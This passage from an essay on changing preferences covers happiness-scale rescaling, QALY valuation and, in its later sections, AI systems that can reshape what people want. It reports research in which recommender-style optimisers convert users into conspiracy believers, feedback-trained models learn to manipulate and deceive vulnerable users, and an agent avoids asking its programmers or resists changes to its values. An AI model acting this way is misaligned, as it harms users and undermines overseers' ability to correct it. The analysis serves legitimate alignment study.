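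For someone studying changed preferences, the assumption that people rescale their answers matters more. Prati and Senik explain that on the treadmill view people's utility functions change over time, while on the rescaling view only their way of reporting changes. Both would produce the same data, and they say that no study has definitively separated them. Prati and Senik's figures assume that rescaling is correct, so they cannot be used to show that people's values have stayed the same.

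In Prati and Senik's analysis of German data from the 1980s, having a child lowered reported satisfaction by 0.15 points. After correction for changes in how people use the scale, the effect was a rise of 0.20 points if only the top of the scale moved, and close to zero if the whole scale shifted. Prati and Senik acknowledge that a birth may change what people think a good life contains. New parents may have come to value time with their child, as Pettigrew expected he might, and so give their childless past a low score. The correction would then treat a change in their values as a change in how they use the scale.

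Harrison avoids relying on people's memories by looking at how major events affect their answers. If a scale stretches, losing a job should move people's answers by less, just as a table measures fewer units on a stretched ruler. He used about 650,000 observations from a German survey between 1991 and 2022 to study five events: starting a relationship, moving in together, separating, losing a spouse and becoming unemployed. Their average effect fell by about 35 per cent. An event that once moved answers by 1 point would now move them by 0.65, which implies that the scale has stretched by about half.

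This assumes that the events still matter as much to people as they used to. Harrison adjusts for people's ages and for how common each event is, because unemployment may hurt less when many neighbours are also out of work. But if Germans have come to care less about living with a partner, the effect of a separation would shrink even if people used the scale in the same way as before.

Evidence from people's actions is also hard to interpret. In an earlier forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, Harrison reported that the link between low satisfaction and actions such as leaving a job or a partner had not weakened, which seemed to count against rescaling. Readers replied that a stretched scale could strengthen or weaken the link, and that such actions may have become easier.

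The numbers carry some information. In experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) found that people treat the steps of a scale as only slightly unequal. Their paper, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, also recalculates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers and reports that slightly unequal steps rarely change whether an effect is positive or negative, but make the relative sizes of effects unreliable. Utilitarians need those sizes to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

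### Patients' or public values in health budgets

Many health agencies compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply each year of life by the value of the person's health. The agencies have to choose whose valuations of health to use, even though researchers disagree about this. According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, the agencies for England and the Netherlands use the public's valuations, while the Swedish agency prefers those of patients.

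The Crohn's figures show that the choice between patients' and the public's values can change a funding decision. Suppose a £58,000 treatment turns severe disease with fistulas into mild disease for ten years. It gains 10 × (0.88 − 0.59) = 2.9 QALYs by the public's values, at £20,000 each, and 10 × (0.87 − 0.69) = 1.8 QALYs by patients' values, at about £32,000 each. An agency that paid up to £25,000 per QALY would fund the treatment only if it used the public's values.

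Using patients' values instead of the public's makes curing patients seem less worthwhile, but makes keeping them alive without improving their health seem more worthwhile. Ten extra years with severe disease and fistulas are worth 6.9 QALYs by patients' values and 5.9 by the public's.

Using happiness instead would strengthen the first effect. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that an agency relying on people's moods might see little reason to prevent paraplegia or kidney failure, since people adapt emotionally to both. The patients would object, because they would sacrifice a great deal to be well.

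*Whom should we ask?* found 82 articles arguing for using either the public's values or patients' values. A common argument for the public's values is that the public pays for health care. This may be a good reason in a democracy, but a preference utilitarian does not give a preference extra weight because the person who has it pays taxes. A common argument for patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. That is a strong reason if the public is mistaken about the illness, but it does not help if both groups know the facts and want different things.

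### What better data would leave open

Better data would still settle many cases, because the fixed-standard rule, the own-life rule and the weighted rule can disagree only if the woman's values have changed. If her answer rose from 4 to 8 only because she used the scale differently, her preferences have not changed, and there is no need to choose between old and new ones. If her life improved by standards she held throughout, all three rules count it as an improvement.

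Most of the medical cases are also easier than hers. Colostomy patients and the public both think it is better to be without a colostomy, and disagree only about how much better. But the woman's old and new preferences rank her two lives in opposite orders. Even if a perfect measurement confirmed that the 6, 1, 2 and 9 in her table are all correct and on one scale, her family would still have to decide whether to count u_old, u_new or some combination.

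Loewenstein and Ubel reach a similar view about health policy. They think researchers can largely overcome the problems of measuring happiness, but that people also care about meaning and about what they are able to do. They conclude that policymakers should combine evidence about happiness with evidence about choices, depending on the context. Combining them is sensible when either kind of evidence may be faulty. But suppose patients and the public both understood severe Crohn's disease perfectly and used the same scale, and patients still valued it at 0.69 and the public at 0.59. The agency would still have to decide whose preferences to use, even though it had nothing left to learn about the disease or about anyone's preferences.

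## What an optimiser does when it can influence preferences

Suppose an AI system knew exactly what everyone wanted and could predict how its actions would change those wants. It would still need a rule for scoring the results, and a weakness in that rule would matter more than it does for a human doctor. An optimiser is a system that searches many possible actions for the one with the highest score, so it will probably find the easiest way to score well, which a doctor may never think of. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system could become very effective at satisfying wants it had helped to induce.

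### Rewards that change with the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard tool of AI research. The standard version describes the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A single reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected total reward. In the extended version, the system's actions can also change a person's state of mind, θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The same step can therefore get different scores from the person as he is today, as he was last year, and as he might have become.

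θ includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, so some changes in it are cases of learning, like Ron's change of mind about his medicine. We could also treat θ as one more feature of the world and write a single reward function that includes it. But someone would still have to decide which version of the person scores each step, much as writing a person's age into her utility function didn't show Broome whether she liked getting older.

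In the main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories at each step. Showing them makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. We can take each step to last a day.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants never to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see them.

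Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he judges it each day. He starts in his natural state, so the first day of influence scores −100. Every later day of influence scores 100, because he now judges it by his influenced preferences.

| Length of plan | Leave Bob alone throughout | Influence him every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | 800 |

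A system that plans at least three days ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects at the start.

This conclusion assumes that the two rows are on a common scale. If we multiply natural Bob's scores by 10, leaving him alone earns 100 a day, and influencing him never reaches the same total. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute such comparisons. They also consider the reply that natural Bob's objection should get a bigger number that grows with the length of the plan. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own numbers, and the two would keep raising them indefinitely.

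### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to step t. The plan has H steps, and the person's state of mind is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. The last column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that H is at least 3.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob |
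|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum over t of R(θ_t, t) | Influences him |
| Final reward | Sum over t of R(θ_H, t) | Influences him |
| Initial reward | Sum over t of R(θ_0, t) | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Sum over t of R(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone |
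| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Sum over t of R(θ_p, t), where θ_p is a state of mind the designer has chosen | Depends on θ_p |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward resembles the own-life rule, applied moment by moment. Recommender systems that maximise a user's total clicks come close to using real-time reward. Final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores what they thought beforehand. Under final reward, influencing Bob produces a higher reward after a single day, because he ends the day as a believer and scores it at 100, whereas he would have scored a day alone at 10. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common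 way of training chatbots, has a similar weakness. People judge an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery or hiding information.

Most of the objectives that avoid influencing Bob perform badly in other cases. Constrained real-time reward rules out teaching and therapy along with manipulation, and in most of the paper's examples the system does no better than it would by doing nothing. A myopic system has no reason to change people for later gain, but it can still change them by accident. It will choose a misleading headline that gets a click today, even if the reader trusts it less tomorrow. It will also keep Bob a believer if he already is one.

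Privileged reward works well if the designer chooses the right state of mind, but this is the same choice a preference utilitarian faces among u_old, u_new and idealised preferences.

### How initial preferences can still lead to influence

The most obvious fault of initial reward, the fixed-standard rule, is that it can lock people in. If Bob is already a believer when the system starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his natural state, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Wei Dai's AI does something similar to a whole population when it fixes its sum at T0. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because as a believer he would still say he wants to stay one.

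More surprisingly, a system can push people away from the preferences it serves. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences, but it is −5 by his new ones, because he misses his new target and worries about it. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's example of wanting to be a poet. In their version, an AI motivates Derek to become one, as he wants, and he then hates the life.

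The fixed-standard rule removes the reward for making people easier to satisfy, but an optimiser may still change their preferences as a means to something else. Natural-shifts reward has the same fault in Charlie's case, because his preferences would have stayed the same without the system.

### Planning further ahead

Bob was safe from a system that planned only two days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies when there are finitely many states, no chance events and two reward functions, and one action in a certain state permanently switches the person from the first function to the second. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, all the best policies make the switch whenever the plan is long enough.

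This happens because switching someone causes a limited loss of satisfaction, while the gain continues for ever. If influencing someone lowers satisfaction by 50 units and then adds 1 unit a day, the gain makes up for the loss after 50 days. A smaller daily gain also makes up for it, but takes longer. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his natural state, but his case works the same way.

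The theorem doesn't establish whether the influence is bad. Teaching a reluctant child to read may also be unpleasant at first and rewarding for decades. Short plans aren't necessarily safe either, as the misleading headline shows. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this sort of clickbait. There may not even be a single cut-off between plan lengths for which influence is optimal and those for which it isn't. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing yields 1 a step. Influence is the best policy for plans of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

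### When every version must agree

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, applies the unanimity rule to all the states of mind a person could reach. It allows a policy to influence the person only if there is no such state in which they would prefer that the system had done nothing.

Natural Bob scores a day alone at 10 and a day of influence at −100, so each day of influence lowers his score by 110. Any policy that includes influence therefore fails the test, which leaves only doing nothing. Influenced Bob would score doing nothing at −100 a day, but his objection has no effect, because a policy only has to be as good as doing nothing. The rule protects Bob by favouring whatever would happen without the system.

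This looks less attractive in another example. Diana is tired and is scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues give tired Diana the same scores as natural Bob, and energised Diana the same scores as influenced Bob. Under ParetoUD, the trainer therefore doesn't nudge her. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but a rule that uses only these scores must treat the two cases alike.

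One could reply that the numbers omit extended preferences. For example, Diana may want to be someone who exercises, and Bob would hate to become a believer. The model's reward functions can't directly score a change from one θ to another, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues recognise. This affects Charlie too. ParetoUD permits the system to make him anxious because every version of him would rather he drank more, and none compares being calm with being anxious. Adding extended preferences would improve the model, but they can change as well, as Paul's did when he became a banker.

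### An agent that is indifferent to its own change

An optimiser's own utility function may also be due to change, such as when its programmers plan to correct it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the difficulty using an agent that considers cake and death equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it foresees that they will say cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask.

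One solution is an agent whose present values already take into account everything it expects to learn, like Effie's opinion of life as a soldier. Armstrong isn't sure how to build one, and proposes a more direct method. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to change to another, v. Leaving aside constants from earlier changes, it then maximises

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch),

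where E stands for the expected value at the time of the switch. Suppose the agent expects to score 50 by v if it switches and 10 by u if it doesn't. Without a correction, it would gain 40 by causing the switch. With the correction, it expects 50 − 50 + 10 = 10 if it switches, the same as if it doesn't. If it expected only 2 by v, the correction would add 8, and it would have no reason to block the switch either.

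After the switch, the two added terms are fixed numbers, so the agent pursues v as if it had never had u. To make sense of "if it does not switch", Armstrong gives the signal a tiny chance of failing permanently. He proves that this agent maximises u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

The agent can still behave oddly. If it can gain 5 units of utility under u today or 8 next month, it will wait for the 8, even if it is going to switch next week and so never collect them. It waits because the correction includes the utility it would have achieved without a switch. It also has no reason to protect the equipment that makes the switch possible, and might take an off switch apart for its materials.

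The method doesn't settle whether the change is good. Armstrong says that getting the agent to adopt desirable values is the much bigger part of the problem. If we gave the woman's doctor a similar correction, life B would get 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, the same as life A. As with the zero-one rule, the doctor would then choose the treatment because it is cheaper, although it would leave her 5 worse off by her old preferences.

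### Experiments with AI systems

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. Simulated users can't show how real people would change, but the result shows that a system can learn such tactics without anyone intending it to.

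In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, for comparison.

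On a scale from 0 to 100, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. But over the month, those who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over time, while the feeling of being understood declined. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve people's mental or social health.

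This somewhat resembles Parfit's drug, because people came to want something more while enjoying it less. But the effects were modest, and the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The trial measured attitudes to AI, so it can't show whether people's other values changed. It provides stronger evidence about training, because developers often train models on people's reactions to brief conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that these early reactions overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

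Researchers have more evidence about persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised a model's persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others. Training a model on whether it had convinced people made it even more persuasive. These figures are weaker evidence about altered preferences, since a person may change her mind because she has learned something true.

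*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. The paper defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. That definition fits these chatbots well, but it would not cover a system that told its users it aimed to satisfy them by changing what they wanted.

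### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual process in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. The system can then appear to be serving its users. Teachers and therapists also influence what people want, so to object to preference laundering without objecting to their work, we need a way to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence.

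Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Maximising real-time reward can cause the illegitimate changes, and maximising initial reward can prevent the legitimate ones. Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person directs it and can stop or redirect it. Someone who keeps going to jazz concerts because he suspects he is missing something, and eventually loves them, easily passes this test. The change fails the test if a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make someone love jazz. Cases where a recommender system makes someone obsessed with jazz by repeatedly showing them videos about it fall somewhere in between.

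This test has an advantage over filtering preferences by their origins because it limits what an optimiser may do without requiring us to ignore the woman's new wishes once she has them. But an optimiser would look for changes that only just pass, such as the doctor's five doses, each of which she could refuse. Like those filters, the test also needs a justification other than the amount of satisfaction it produces.

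Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is too cautious because it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that a system should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict among her immediate wants, her goals, her long-term commitments and her values.
- Judging by the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
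- Her preferences must not move too far from those she would have had under some baseline policy, either at any one time or in total.
- It must not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must preserve her ability to shape her own future.

The woman's treatment could pass most of these, because afterwards she is content, her wants are consistent, and she believes nothing false. The limit on how far her preferences may move gives her more protection, but it could also exclude good influences. The limit applies to the distance from the baseline added up over every period, so a lasting change of 1 unit uses up an allowance of 20 in 20 periods, even if the change is a pupil's new love of music. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be what a human tutor would do.

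They leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of each limit, and acknowledge that these are partly moral choices. In the woman's case, the baseline could decide whether the treatment is allowed. Compared with a life in which she goes on longing for home, the treatment changes her preferences a great deal and would probably exceed the limit. The distance is much smaller if the baseline is the life of an emigrant who gradually comes to love the place where she lives, so the treatment might then be allowed.
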